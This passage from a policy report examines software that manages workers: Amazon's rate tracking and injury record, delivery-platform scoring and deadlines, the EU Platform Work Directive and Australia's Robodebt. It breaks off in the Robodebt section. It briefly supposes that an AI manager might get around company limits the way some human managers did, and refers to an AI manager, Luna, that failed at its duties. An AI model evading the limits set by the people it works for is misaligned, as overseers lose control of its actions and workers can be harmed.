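Luna did worst at the parts of its job that most resemble TCAS. Issuing a warning after a third late arrival and refusing a seventh consecutive shift are narrow tasks with clear measurements. An ordinary program could do both without a language model, and it would still have had the handbook in August, when Luna no longer did.

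## Work rates set by software in Amazon warehouses

Amazon's warehouse software keeps count, which Luna failed to do. It tracks how many items each worker handles, times the pauses between them and starts disciplinary action against the slowest workers. The company runs over 1,000 warehouses in the United States, with more than 740,000 workers. The software is rule-based and has none of Luna's freedom to decide, so it is a precedent for AI managers rather than an example of one.

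Much of what outsiders know about the system comes from *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate's health, education, labor and pensions (HELP) committee. It followed an 18-month investigation under Senator Bernie Sanders. Nearly 500 current and former workers contacted the staff, who interviewed 135 of them. Workers supplied more than 1,400 documents, photographs and videos, and Amazon supplied 285 documents. Spencer, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected that members of both parties had not signed the interim version, and the final report also came from one side. The workers' accounts are good evidence of how the system works. They are poor evidence of how many people it hurts, because the workers volunteered and injured or angry people are probably more likely to do so.

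### From the delivery promise to the worker's screen

At the top of this control structure, executives promise customers fast delivery, and corporate systems set goals for each warehouse. Software then applies three measures to each worker who has a computer at their station:

- **Rate** is the number of tasks per hour. Workers told the committee of expected rates of up to 350 an hour for putting items into storage, 450 for picking them out again, and 600 for sealing small packages. The last is one package every six seconds, or 5,400 in a ten-hour shift with an hour of breaks.
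- **Takt time** is the average number of seconds between scans. One worker had to average 13 seconds or less, and stretching, trips to the toilet and machine faults all counted against the average.
- **Unknown idle time** accumulates when a worker is inactive or logged out without a valid reason. Once it passes an hour in a shift, Amazon calls it "time off task".

Floor managers enforce these measures. At several warehouses, a program called Apollo gives them a daily list of audits, and they have to coach the slowest workers. One audit form includes a check of whether the worker takes less than a second to read the screen. The managers' superiors judge them on the same numbers. The system also flags the slowest 5% of people doing the same job at the same site for possible discipline. Repeated write-ups end in dismissal, although Amazon told the committee that this happens to very few workers.

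People still make some of the decisions, but their involvement doesn't always make the outcome more lenient. In December 2023 a worker said that 48 minutes of idle time were due to several trips to the toilet. The manager excused 14 minutes, for the walk there and back, and issued a written warning for the other 34.

Amazon denies that it has fixed quotas. In its published reply to the committee, it says it bases expectations on what the team at a site accomplishes in a given week, adjusted for factors such as the season, so it asks only for what the vast majority already manage. The committee calls this a word game, and its evidence includes a photograph of a whiteboard with expected rates of 250 and 600 units an hour. Both descriptions can be true, because an expected rate can change every week and still be a quota for the person who has to meet it.

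When the expected rate rises with the team's pace, a worker can also face discipline without slowing down. In 2020, Amazon's system flagged workers in the slowest 5% only if they also worked at half the expected rate or less. Suppose the expected rate is 300 items an hour and one of the slowest workers picks a steady 160. The cutoff is 150, so the worker isn't flagged. If the rest of the team speeds up by 10% and the expected rate follows, the cutoff rises to 165, and the same worker, still picking 160, now faces discipline. A pace that most people can manage for a week may still injure some of them over a year.

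### What the software observes

| Recorded by the rate system | Not recorded by it |
|---|---|
| Each scan, and the seconds since the last one | Pain and fatigue |
| Items per hour, compared with the target and with co-workers | Whether the worker lifted safely or used the ladder |
| Minutes of inactivity | The reason for a pause, unless a manager asks |
| Errors, such as scanning the wrong item | Injuries that the worker has not reported |

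A worker in Pennsylvania picked 212 items an hour before hurting a shoulder unloading boxes, and could manage only 55 several months later. The rate system shows this drop without showing that the worker was injured.

Amazon does collect some of the missing information in other ways, through first-aid centres, an anonymous ethics line and an app called Dragonfly. Amazon reports in its safety update for 2025 that more than 200,000 employees used Dragonfly that year to submit safety suggestions. Each submission goes first to the employee's manager, and to the site's leaders if necessary. This works well for reporting a hazard such as a dark walkway, but it is less promising for a complaint about pace, because the manager who receives it is also responsible for the site's output. Amazon has since let employees rate their manager's response, which may help.

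Workers also described conflicting instructions. Training videos tell them to bend at the knees, lift and step forward, but several said that nobody who did this could meet the required rate. Others skipped the ladder or lifted heavy items without asking for help. They obeyed the rate that the software measured but broke safety instructions that it didn't measure. The second prediction, that harm comes through lower controllers that obey correctly, therefore has the same difficulty here as at Bhopal.

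### The injury record

US employers must record any work injury that needs more than first aid or leads to lost days, restricted duties or a transfer. Warehouses report these records to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal safety regulator. The committee used them to calculate Amazon's rates, and took the comparison from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Both are injuries per 100 full-time workers:

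| Year | Amazon warehouses | All US warehouses with 1,000 or more employees |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9.01 | 5.8 |
| 2020 | 6.59 | 5.5 |
| 2021 | 7.64 | 6.7 |
| 2022 | 6.97 | 6.8 |
| 2023 | 6.54 | 5.4 |

Amazon prefers this comparison because the buildings it counts have 1,400 employees on average. But in 2023 Amazon employed nearly 80% of everyone who worked in US warehouses of that size, so the average largely reflects its own rate. The rate for all US warehouses that year was 4.8. The committee found that the rate at warehouses Amazon does not run was only a little over half of Amazon's in every year from 2017 to 2023. Amazon does better in parcel delivery, where it reports a 2023 rate of 6.3 against an industry average of 9.7.

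Amazon also cites a 28% fall in its US rate from 2019 to 2023 as progress. The size of the fall depends heavily on the starting year, since the warehouse rates in the table fell by 27% from 2019 but by less than 1% from 2020.

The Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver* (2025) found that 38% of Amazon's US workers in 2024 were at sites where the injury rate had risen since the year before. The centre is a coalition of labour unions, but it uses the data that Amazon gives OSHA. It reports that Amazon employed 39% of US warehouse workers in 2024 and had 56% of the industry's serious injuries. An Amazon warehouse worker was therefore about twice as likely to have a serious injury as one elsewhere ((56/39) / (44/61) ≈ 2).

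Amazon reports that the injury rate in its US warehouses fell by 16% between 2024 and 2025, and by 39% between 2019 and 2025. Applying the 39% drop to the committee's 2019 figure gives about 5.5 injuries per 100 workers in 2025, while a news summary titled *'Get back to work'* gives 5. This is real progress, but it falls short of Amazon's 2021 pledge to halve its injury rate by 2025, which would have meant a rate of about 3.3 measured from 2020 or 4.5 measured from 2019. *Fewer Injuries, Fewer Counters* (Gelman, 2026) gives a 2025 rate of 2.3 for private employers of all kinds.

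Amazon's most impressive safety figure is a 79% fall over six years in warehouse injuries that kept the worker off the job for at least a day. Some of that fall may come from Amazon giving injured workers lighter jobs instead of sending them home. The Nation (2024) cites an analysis by the National Employment Law Project, an advocacy group, which put Amazon's rate of injuries leading to such "light duty" at 5.1 per 100 workers, compared with an average of 1.6 at other companies' warehouses.

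### Soteria and Elderwand

Amazon itself has studied the connection between pace and injury. The committee learned of two of these studies from an Amazon employee's testimony in a legal case in Washington state, and Amazon then handed over some of the documents.

Project Soteria began in 2020 to find out why injuries at Amazon's warehouses had fallen 40% below their 2019 level in the first months of the pandemic. In March the company had stopped monitoring work rates, paused automatic write-ups for slow work and allowed unlimited unpaid time off. The team analysed more than 4 million data points on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks, and tested 42 variables that might explain the fall. At some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first write-up for speed. Every 15 extra hours of flexible time off was associated with a 15% lower likelihood of a reported injury. The team concluded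 that the pause in write-ups had helped to reduce injuries.

The team asked to keep the pause while it continued its research, and to test more generous time off. Senior leaders refused and asked for proposals that would reduce injuries without "negatively impacting rate/productivity". The team then looked for the highest rate that would leave injuries unchanged. For picking, that rate was 341 items an hour, up from 282, but only with full staffing and more than seven times as much unpaid time off, among other changes. In October 2020 Amazon narrowed automatic write-ups from the slowest 5% to the slowest 3%, but later went back to 5%.

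A smaller trial in 2021 moved pickers to another job for at least a quarter of each shift. Musculoskeletal injuries, the strains and sprains that make up more than half of Amazon's recordable injuries, fell by 50%. The picking rate dropped from 300 to 260 an hour, then rose above 300. The trial covered one warehouse for about three months, so chance could explain much of the drop in injuries, but the result deserved a larger trial. Amazon says publicly that it uses some form of job rotation, but the committee could not establish whether it came from this project.

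In about 2021, Project Elderwand looked for a safe number of repetitions. It set an upper limit of 1,940 items in a ten-hour shift for pickers in robotic warehouses. The average was 2,398, and at some sites people picked more than 3,000. The team proposed that the software stop assigning items to anyone who was working too fast and show them an instruction to rest.

The committee quotes Elderwand's estimate that the limit would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal injury by 19.1%. The limit would also reduce the number of items by 19.1%, from 2,398 to 1,940, so the estimate seems to be based on risk falling in proportion to repetitions. But Elderwand also found that each additional 100 items raises the risk of injury by 0.7% to 0.9%. At that rate, the limit would reduce risk by only 3% or 4%, though the two estimates may refer to different kinds of injury.

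### Amazon's reply

Amazon calls the report's main premise fundamentally flawed. It argues that if speed caused injuries, they would have risen as deliveries got faster, but that they fell instead. It attributes faster delivery to storing products closer to customers and using fewer steps, not to pushing people harder. This is a fair answer to anyone who infers a dangerous pace from fast delivery, but it doesn't address Elderwand's findings, which were based on the physical demands on workers' backs.

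Amazon writes that it never used the Soteria document and that its own economists found the analysis flawed. It says of Elderwand that a pilot showed the forced breaks were ineffective. According to the details given to the committee, however, the planned trial was too small to measure any effect on injuries. An Amazon witness also testified that the software had been unable to enforce the limit, which means the limit was not tested.

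Amazon also objects to the witness evidence, calculating that 135 people are about 0.018% of its frontline workforce and noting that it can't check anonymous accounts. It says that the on-screen games that reward fast work are voluntary, that its first-aid centres provide only first aid, and that its record-keeping faults were small clerical errors. The improvements it lists include adjustable workstations, and algorithms that direct people to store and pick products between shoulder and mid-thigh height, which reduced cumulative force on the lower back by 5% on average.

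Amazon's strongest point is the case in Washington state, where the labour department had cited it for ergonomic hazards and, in one instance, alleged that it wilfully put workers at risk. After six weeks of testimony, a judge vacated the citations, ruling that the department had not established that the pace of work was hazardous. Amazon says the decision survived an appeal. Both sides could question witnesses at the hearing, unlike in the Senate investigation. However, the ruling does not establish that the pace is safe.

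### Does the pace cause the injuries?

Amazon's higher injury rate could have other causes, and its internal studies conflict. In 2022 its leaders asked a second team, Core AI, to check Soteria's proposal to test a gap of 10 to 15 seconds between the robotic shelves that arrive at a worker's station. Core AI found that workers who averaged 250 units an hour had just over half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. It suggested that slow workers were more prone to injury, which it called "frailty", and recommended against the trial, which Amazon then dropped.

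Core AI had no data on the rates that workers were supposed to reach, and it acknowledged that it could not follow individuals over time. The Pennsylvania worker with the bad shoulder would have appeared in its data as a slow worker with an injury, although the injury came first. But Soteria's finding about write-ups has a similar weakness. Write-ups go to slow workers, and some of them are slow because they are already in pain.

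The pandemic pause avoids this problem because it applied to everyone, but much else changed in March 2020. An Amazon economist testified that Soteria had not properly controlled for those changes. Injury reporting may also have changed. A worker with a sore back and unlimited time off can stay home without reporting it, so some of the apparent benefit of flexible time may reflect fewer reports rather than fewer injuries.

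Robotics and the type of work clearly matter. A third internal analysis, with data from 2017 to 2022, found a strong correlation between productivity and injury in robotic warehouses for small items, but a weak one or none in several other kinds of building. The analysis did not control for how long people had worked there. In the robotic buildings, robots bring shelves to the worker, often one straight after another, so they partly set the pace. Robotics is therefore one way a high work rate can cause injury, and an analysis that fully adjusted for it would remove part of the effect it was trying to measure.

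Staff turnover could explain part of the gap with other companies, since new workers lack practice. The Strategic Organizing Center's *Same Day Injury* found that injury levels rose by as much as 59% during Amazon's busiest periods in 2023. Warehouses also have longer hours and more new staff at those times, which makes it harder to attribute the rise to work rates.

Poor record-keeping probably hides injuries and makes Amazon look safer than it is. At a warehouse in Texas, OSHA found that Amazon had listed only 7% of 476 injuries as recordable. At one in New York, it found 11 unrecorded injuries in a month and a half. Underreporting could exaggerate the difference between Amazon's injury rate and its competitors' only if the competitors underreport even more. Amazon objects that competitors file injuries under different industry codes, which could affect the comparison either way.

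None of these internal studies went through peer review, and Amazon has not released the data behind them. Elderwand and the job-rotation trial are the most convincing, because they concern one job and a plausible physical mechanism. Together they make it likely that the number of repetitions causes some injuries. They don't show how much of the twofold gap comes from pace, let alone from the software that monitors it.

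### A human goal and its automated enforcement

People chose the goal. The rate software had no information about pain, but the people above it knew that pace might be a problem. The leaders who rejected Soteria's first proposals had an analysis linking speed-based discipline to injury, and their stated concern was productivity. This counts against the third prediction, that a high-level controller learns late and from condensed reports. Amazon's leaders had one of the largest injury datasets ever assembled by an employer, within months of the events.

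A foreman with a stopwatch can time only a few people a day and may make allowances for someone having a bad morning. Amazon's software times everyone on every item, so a target that is slightly too high affects the whole workforce, as the first prediction implies. Elderwand's proposal shows that the same software could have limited repetitions as consistently as it enforces a rate, because a program that assigns the next item can also withhold it. Managers decided not to impose such a limit.

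An AI manager with more discretion would start with the same gaps in its information if Amazon connected it to the same scans and timers. This case doesn't show whether it would push people as hard. Luna had a profit target and still granted leave when the shop had to close. An agent that could talk to workers might ask the Pennsylvania picker what had happened and lower the target. It might also get around limits, as some of Amazon's human managers did. Company policy forbids prizes for working faster, but some warehouses held "power hours" with prizes for the quickest workers.

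### Quota laws

California passed the first warehouse quota law, AB 701, in 2021. Engadget's *Senate probe* traces it to Amazon workers' accounts of skipping toilet breaks and risking injury to keep up. The law took effect in 2022 and covers large warehouse employers. In STAMP's terms, it adds constraints and feedback:

- An employer may not impose a quota that prevents workers from taking breaks, using the toilet or following safety law, and may not punish anyone for missing such a quota.
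- Each worker must receive a written description of every quota and of the penalty for missing it.
- Workers can ask for the last 90 days of their own speed data.
- If a site's or an employer's injury rate is at least 1.5 times the warehouse average, the state's labor commissioner must consider an investigation.

The last rule gives the regulator a signal that does not depend on a complaint, but Amazon's size weakens that signal because the company's own injuries raise the average it is compared with. In 2023, Amazon's national warehouse injury rate was nearly twice the rate at other US warehouses but only 1.36 times the average for all US warehouses, which is below the threshold. Individual sites can still exceed the threshold. Amazon's worst site, in Spokane, Washington, had 27 injuries per 100 workers.

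New York, Minnesota and Washington have passed similar laws, which focus on disclosure and on time for breaks and safety. None of the four rules above limits the number of repetitions, so a rate of 600 an hour can be lawful if the employer discloses it and workers can meet it safely. A 2024 federal bill would have gone further by requiring OSHA to write a standard on ergonomic hazards. Senator Markey's office (2024) also describes the bill as prohibiting dangerous speed quotas. The next section covers broader laws on automated management, which apply beyond warehouses.

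In June 2024 California fined Amazon nearly $6 million over its quotas. Amazon responded that it has no fixed quotas, so the law's effect may depend on how "quota" is defined. The fine was about 20 times what OSHA had proposed for more than 50 violations over two years, but Amazon's profits in 2023 averaged that amount in under an hour and a half.

Enforcement in New York has depended heavily on workers. In October 2026 a coalition of labour and community groups asked the state's labor department to investigate Amazon, according to the International Brotherhood of Teamsters' *Coalition Demands New York Department of Labor Investigate Amazon Safety Violations* (2026). The Open Society Foundations' *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable* describes how union members at one New York warehouse won a state investigation after injuries there. Complaints to the state are the kind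 of channel the fifth prediction calls for, because they bypass the company's managers and reach someone who can impose a penalty.

There is little evidence yet on whether the quota laws reduce injuries. Amazon's national injury rate has fallen since 2021, but the company also changed its equipment and procedures in that period. A fair test would compare warehouses of the same type in states with and without a quota law, before and after the law took effect. OSHA's site-by-site records would make this possible if warehouses in both groups of states record injuries equally well.

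## Delivery platforms and the laws on automated management

Delivery platforms also use software to set the pace of work, but their riders work in traffic, and many platforms treat them as self-employed. Warehouse quota laws do not cover these riders. The European Union has instead written general rules for software that directs people's work. Italy's data protection authority has examined one platform in detail, and its findings show the problems such rules need to fix.

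### How a platform directs its riders

When a customer orders a meal, the platform's software estimates how long the delivery will take, offers the order to a rider, calculates the pay and afterwards asks the customer for a rating. It can also suspend the rider's account. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). Besides delivery and taxi services, the apps now organise cleaning, care work and translation.

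Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), a decision by the Italian authority, describes the system at Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the Spanish delivery company Glovo. At 4 p.m. every Monday and Thursday, the app opened new shifts for booking, and riders with a high "excellence score" could book first. In Rome and Milan some shifts filled every day, so riders with low scores got less work. During a shift, another algorithm assigned each order based on the rider's vehicle, position and phone battery level, and the distances involved.

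The authority had already examined an earlier version of the score for a decision in 2021. Portolano Cavallo's *Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence* lists the weights in that version, and the 2024 decision gives the later ones for Florence:

| Component | Earlier version | Florence, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Orders delivered | 10% | 45% |
| Work in high-demand hours | 35% | 17% |
| Customers' ratings | 15% | 33% |
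| Restaurants' and shops' ratings | 5% | – |
| Productivity on the platform | 35% | – |
| Booked shifts the rider missed | – | 5% |

The later score was also relative, because the software stretched the scores in each city to fill the range from 0 to 5. If the worst rider had 4 and the best had 5, a rider with 4.2 ended up with 1. Neither version counted accidents or traffic offences, and in Florence almost half of the score depended on the number of orders delivered, which gave riders a reason to hurry.

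The score is a fixed formula, so, like Amazon's rate software, it is a precedent for AI managers rather than an example of one. Travel-time estimates are closer to current AI because a platform can learn them from past trips.

### When speeding sets the deadline

Setting deadlines from past trips can push riders to speed, and their faster trips then shorten the deadlines further. Suppose a trip takes 20 minutes at a legal speed and 15 minutes for a rider who speeds. The platform sets the deadline at the average of recent trips and penalises anyone who is late. If 40% of riders speed, the deadline is 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 20 = 18 minutes, and the careful riders are two minutes late every time. If half of these careful riders start speeding to protect their income, 70% of all riders speed and the next deadline is 16.5 minutes. Once the remaining careful riders have started speeding or quit, the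 deadline falls to 15 minutes.

In STAMP's terms, the process model is wrong about how much time the trip needs, and the unsafe behaviour it causes supplies the feedback that keeps it wrong. The error is hard to detect from inside the system because the predictions are accurate: the platform predicts 15 minutes, and the riders take 15 minutes. According to GRC World Forums, the Italian authority's 2021 decision ordered Foodinho to check the accuracy of its data, including estimated and actual delivery times. The order is sensible, but in this example the check would find no discrepancy. The platform needs data on how long the trip takes at a legal speed, and its recent records no longer include any trips made at one.

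A safety margin can stop the spiral early. Adding two minutes would bring the first deadline back to 20 minutes. However, the margin a careful rider needs is five minutes multiplied by the share of riders who speed, so a platform that doesn't know this share can't tell whether its margin is enough. A minimum time calculated from distances and speed limits would be more reliable if it allowed for traffic, slow kitchens and stairs.

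Something similar seems to have happened in China. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published *Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System*, which reported that the maximum time for a three-kilometre delivery had fallen from an hour in 2016 to 38 minutes in 2018. It described the same loop, in which riders broke traffic rules to avoid being late and the system then used their short delivery times to set even shorter limits. Better routing and more experienced riders could also explain part of the fall, and the magazine had no access to the algorithms.

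The platforms responded within days. Ele.me added a button that let customers offer to wait 5 or 10 minutes longer, and Meituan promised riders eight minutes of flexibility. In 2021 Chinese regulators told platforms not to use the strictest algorithm as the standard for judging riders. Meituan then disclosed that it calculated four delivery-time estimates for each order and used the longest. This is an improvement, but if all four are based on the same riders' past trips, they will all shrink as riders speed up. Meituan later committed to phasing out deductions for late orders by the end of 2025, which is more promising because it weakens riders' reason to speed.

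### Time pressure and crashes

Riders often say that time pressure makes them take risks. For *The health and safety risks for people who drive for work in the gig economy*, Christie and Ward (2019) interviewed 48 people and surveyed 200 drivers and riders in the United Kingdom. Of the survey respondents, 47% agreed that time pressure could make them exceed the speed limit, 30% said that they had gone through a red light because of it, and 42% had been in a collision that damaged their vehicle.

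These percentages are large, but the sample was small and people chose whether to answer. The survey also had no comparison group, and someone who spends all day in city traffic will have more collisions than an ordinary commuter even with generous deadlines. The survey is much better evidence for a link between pressure and risky riding than for any estimate of how many additional crashes result.

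Ratings may work the same way as deadlines. Simet and Bacciarelli, who work for Human Rights Watch, report that drivers in a dozen countries accepted rides they considered unsafe because refusing could lower their ratings and endanger their accounts. Low pay adds to the pressure. They cite a survey of about 1,000 delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux who earned less than €4 an hour after expenses. A rider who earns that little and is paid by the delivery has a reason to hurry whatever the deadline, so changing the algorithm alone might not achieve much.

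A platform could settle much of this with its own data. It could lengthen deadlines in randomly chosen districts, keep hourly pay the same, and compare speeds and injuries with those in the other districts. It could calculate speeds from the location records it already collects. For injuries, it would need a separate source, such as insurance claims or hospital records, because a rider who fears losing work may not report a fall.

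### The Foodinho decisions

In its first decision, in 2021, the Italian authority fined Foodinho €2.6 million. It found that the company had no procedure for riders to obtain human intervention or contest an algorithm's decision. According to ESM Magazine, Glovo replied that it used a range of measures to ensure fair results. Foodinho challenged the decision in court.

The second investigation began after Sebastian Galassi, a Foodinho rider, had a fatal road accident in Florence while making a delivery on 1 October 2022. The company told the authority that an employee had disabled his account by hand, to prevent anyone else from using it, and that the system had then sent Galassi a standard deactivation message by mistake. The software required a reason for disabling an account, and the employee chose "other" because the list had no entry for a rider's death.

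The decision concerns data protection and does not examine what caused the accident, so it is no evidence that the algorithm did. But it does show how little the system could represent about the people it managed. Several of the authority's other findings concern wrong or missing feedback:

- Bugs closed the app during facial recognition checks. The system recorded these as failed checks, which could block a rider without justification.
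- Riders could not see which customer or order a bad rating came from, so they had little basis for contesting it.
- A leftover program had given every Italian rider the same fictitious rating of 4.5 since 2021. Foodinho did not use this rating in Italy, and learned of its existence only from the inspection.
- Operators at outside call centres had deactivated riders, although Foodinho could not show that it had given them instructions for doing so.

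In 2022 the company deactivated 6,369 accounts and blocked accounts 53,861 times. That year 36,545 riders made at least one delivery, so there was about one deactivation for every six active riders and about 1.5 blocks per active rider. Many blocks had ordinary causes, such as an expired document or a rider holding too much cash, and a few, such as those for medical checks, could protect the rider.

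Foodinho denied that any of its decisions were fully automated. It said that its staff checked deactivations by hand and that riders had six days to respond before a deactivation became final. It also said that it never deactivated anyone for refusing orders, and that it could not avoid some standard messages because it had contracted 120,857 riders since 2016. As evidence of human supervision, it submitted an expert report that found 198 manual changes to scores and shifts across Italy in seven days.

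The authority considered 198 changes far too few for a workforce of thousands. A low number could also mean that the score rarely needed correcting. The stronger objection is that people made these changes after the software had set the scores and shifts, so the changes didn't show that people took part in the original scoring. For deactivations, the authority noted that the expert had assumed a much lower workload than the real one, and that some grounds left a reviewer nothing to decide. It applied a test from European guidelines that requires a reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data.

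The authority imposed a second fine, of €5 million, and banned Foodinho from processing riders' biometric data. The company also had to prevent discriminatory use of customers' ratings, according to Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024). This time the company did not contest the measures. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre reports that Foodinho chose to pay a reduced fine and obtained another 90 days to make the changes.

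LaPresse (2026) reported in January that four riders were suing Foodinho in Milan over their employment status and pay. The judge had asked for records of shifts and the incentive system, but the company said that it had deleted the historical data from May 2025 onwards, on the instructions of its privacy officer and after abolishing the incentive system. Privacy rules that limit how long a company keeps data can therefore leave a court without the records it needs to reconstruct how the software treated people.

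### The Platform Work Directive as a new control structure

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, still allows platforms to use software to assign orders and calculate scores, but it adds control loops around that software. Foodinho had most of these loops only nominally or not at all.

The transparency rules require a platform to tell workers which data its systems use, how much each main parameter counts and on what grounds it suspends accounts. Workers' representatives and, on request, authorities get a detailed version. This helps riders build a correct mental model of their controller and lets outsiders look for missing constraints. Florence's riders would have learned that deliveries counted for 45% of their score. Disclosure would help less with the spiralling deadline, because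 a platform could truthfully say that it uses "historical travel times" without anyone realising that riders achieved those times by speeding. The platform must also announce changes that affect working conditions, but an estimate that falls by a few seconds a week may never look like a change.

The Directive requires human oversight, which adds a control loop above the algorithm. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how automated decisions affect people, with workers' representatives involved. The staff who do this need the authority to override the software, and the Directive protects them from dismissal for using that authority. Two years is a long feedback lag. If 1,000 riders each make 15 deliveries a day, a bad estimate could affect 1,000 × 15 × 730 ≈ 11 million deliveries between evaluations. After an evaluation, the platform must change or withdraw a system only if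 it finds a high risk of discrimination or an infringement of someone's rights, so a rise in crashes alone does not trigger this duty.

The Directive also requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account, or any equally harmful decision. Simet and Bacciarelli report that the Dutch authorities fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for dismissing drivers through automated systems. But a rule about dismissal may not cover a low score that leaves a rider with the worst shifts, even if the rider eventually quits. Losing shifts because of illness also gives riders an incentive to work while ill. In 2020, a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully reduced riders' access to shifts after absences, including those due to illness or strikes.

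Human review lets the affected worker contest a decision through a channel that starts outside the software. The platform must give written reasons for a suspension by the day it takes effect, provide a contact person, and answer a request for review within two weeks. Errors appear common enough to justify such review. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. If the answers are accurate, about one respondent in six or seven had lost access to work without doing anything wrong. The Directive does not require the platform to keep the account open during the review, so a worker whose complaint succeeds can still lose two weeks' income.

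The review also depends on what evidence the reviewer can see. When a bug closed Foodinho's app during a facial recognition check, the record showed a failed check. A conscientious reviewer with full authority who saw only that record would have confirmed the block. The Directive requires reviewers to have competence, training and authority, but it doesn't require them to have independent evidence. A better procedure would show the reviewer the rider's account and the app's crash log before the system's conclusion. Humans reviewed and carried out Luna's dismissal recommendation, which would satisfy the rule that a human must decide. In that case, the reviewers knew facts that the software had lost.

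Only the rules on safety and health create a feedback loop from road accidents to the design of the algorithm. The platform must evaluate the risk of accidents, as well as psychosocial and ergonomic risks, check whether its safeguards are adequate and take preventive measures. It may not use its systems in a way that "puts undue pressure on platform workers" or otherwise endangers them. The riders in the constructed example needed this constraint. A labour inspector could ask what speed a deadline implies and compare it with the speed limit.

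These rules protect only people who have an employment relationship or whom the law treats as having one. Self-employed riders lack this protection, though they use the same roads and often the same app. They do have the rights to transparency, human oversight and, with some exceptions, review. The Directive partly compensates by presuming employment where the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise. A rider may still have to bring a case before the safety duties apply, and correcting a delivery deadline this way is slow.

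The Directive also bans platforms from using personal data to infer a worker's health or emotional state. This prevents much intrusive surveillance, but it may remove useful feedback by stopping a platform from detecting exhaustion in the way someone rides. Riders would then have to report exhaustion themselves, so the required reporting channels, the protection against retaliation and the right to communicate privately with colleagues and representatives become more important.

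Subcontracting can break the control structure completely. If a platform hires riders through a small fleet company, the fleet company is their employer, but the platform's software still sets the pace of work. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) describes this as a structural problem in German food delivery and supports a call by the Bundesrat, which represents Germany's states, for platforms to employ their riders directly. The Directive requires equal protection for riders hired through intermediaries but lets each country decide how to provide it.

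### Four countries on time

Member states had to bring the Directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), which relies on a survey by the news site EUobserver. About ten other states had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the Directive. Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft.

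On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). The EU's Court of Justice can fine states that are late, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million over a directive that protects whistleblowers. But a fine that comes years later does little for a rider whose account is suspended in the meantime. It is too early to say whether the Directive reduces accidents, because even the four countries that met the deadline have had the rules for only a short time.

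### What employers and unions want

Employers object most to uncertainty and to the duty to consult. Littler, a law firm that represents employers, calls the duty to consult workers' representatives about algorithms onerous, partly because systems of representation differ so much between countries. When the text was agreed, Move EU, a lobby group whose members include Uber and Bolt, complained that it failed to harmonise the rules and created more legal uncertainty for drivers. Uber asked for national laws that protect workers "while maintaining the independence they prefer", according to Delano.

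The complaint about harmonisation is partly justified, because each country applies its own definition of employment. The argument that riders are independent is weaker where software ranks them against each other and decides who may book the busy shifts. Consultation has drawbacks for safety as well as for business, since it could delay a change that gives riders longer deadlines. But the duty to consult applies only when platforms introduce systems or substantially change them, and riders know things about the road that the platform's data do not contain.

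Unions mostly fear that the national laws will be too weak. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, reports warnings that some countries plan to weaken existing labour law, although under the Directive's own terms it is not a valid ground for reducing protection. In Greece, fourteen delivery workers' unions asked the labour ministry's legislative committee for stronger protections in October (Simits, 2026, *Delivery workers demand stronger protections*). At an event described in the European Trade Union Confederation's *Clock ticking for national governments on platform directive*, a rider said that the lack of a guaranteed basic rate of pay had put their physical and mental health at risk. The rider spoke anonymously for fear of reprisals, and that fear is a reason to doubt that a complaint form inside the app will bring in much information about safety.

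### California and the International Labour Organization

California's legislature passed a narrower bill, SB 7, that was not limited to platforms. It would have prohibited employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline, dismiss or deactivate a worker, and would have required notice that such systems were in use. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, objecting that the notice requirements covered even innocuous tools. His objection applies more to the notices than to the ban on automated dismissal, which would have affected far fewer programs.

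The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency where governments, employers and workers negotiate labour standards, went further in June 2026 by adopting Convention No. 193, the first global treaty on platform work. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions (Co-op News, *International Labour Conference adopts first convention on decent work*). The convention covers subjects including pay, safety and health, social security and algorithmic management (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

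The Convention is stronger than the Directive on occupational safety and health. According to Bot Populi, its safety and health protections apply to platform workers regardless of how the law classifies them, so a self-employed rider would not first have to prove an employment relationship. But the Convention binds only countries that have ratified it and put it into national law (Garcia, 2026, *ILO adopts a convention setting standards for the gig economy*).

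## Robodebt, an automated compliance check built on averaged data

In 2015, the Australian government began automatically checking the past incomes of people on social security benefits, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. Like riders covered by the Platform Work Directive, these people could contest decisions. They could turn to a tribunal and an ombudsman, but it still took more than four years to stop an unlawful rule. Robodebt used rule-based software, so it is a precedent for AI compliance checkers with wide reach rather than an example of one.

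### An average that was wrong in every fortnight

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings to the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits. The tax office had separate figures from employers, which often covered a whole financial year.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, established how the software used the two sets. According to the inquiry's overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), it worked in four steps:

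1. The software compared the employer's figure with what the person had reported.
2. If the two differed, the department told the person to explain the difference online.
3. If the person did not reply, did not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, the software divided that figure evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had stated.
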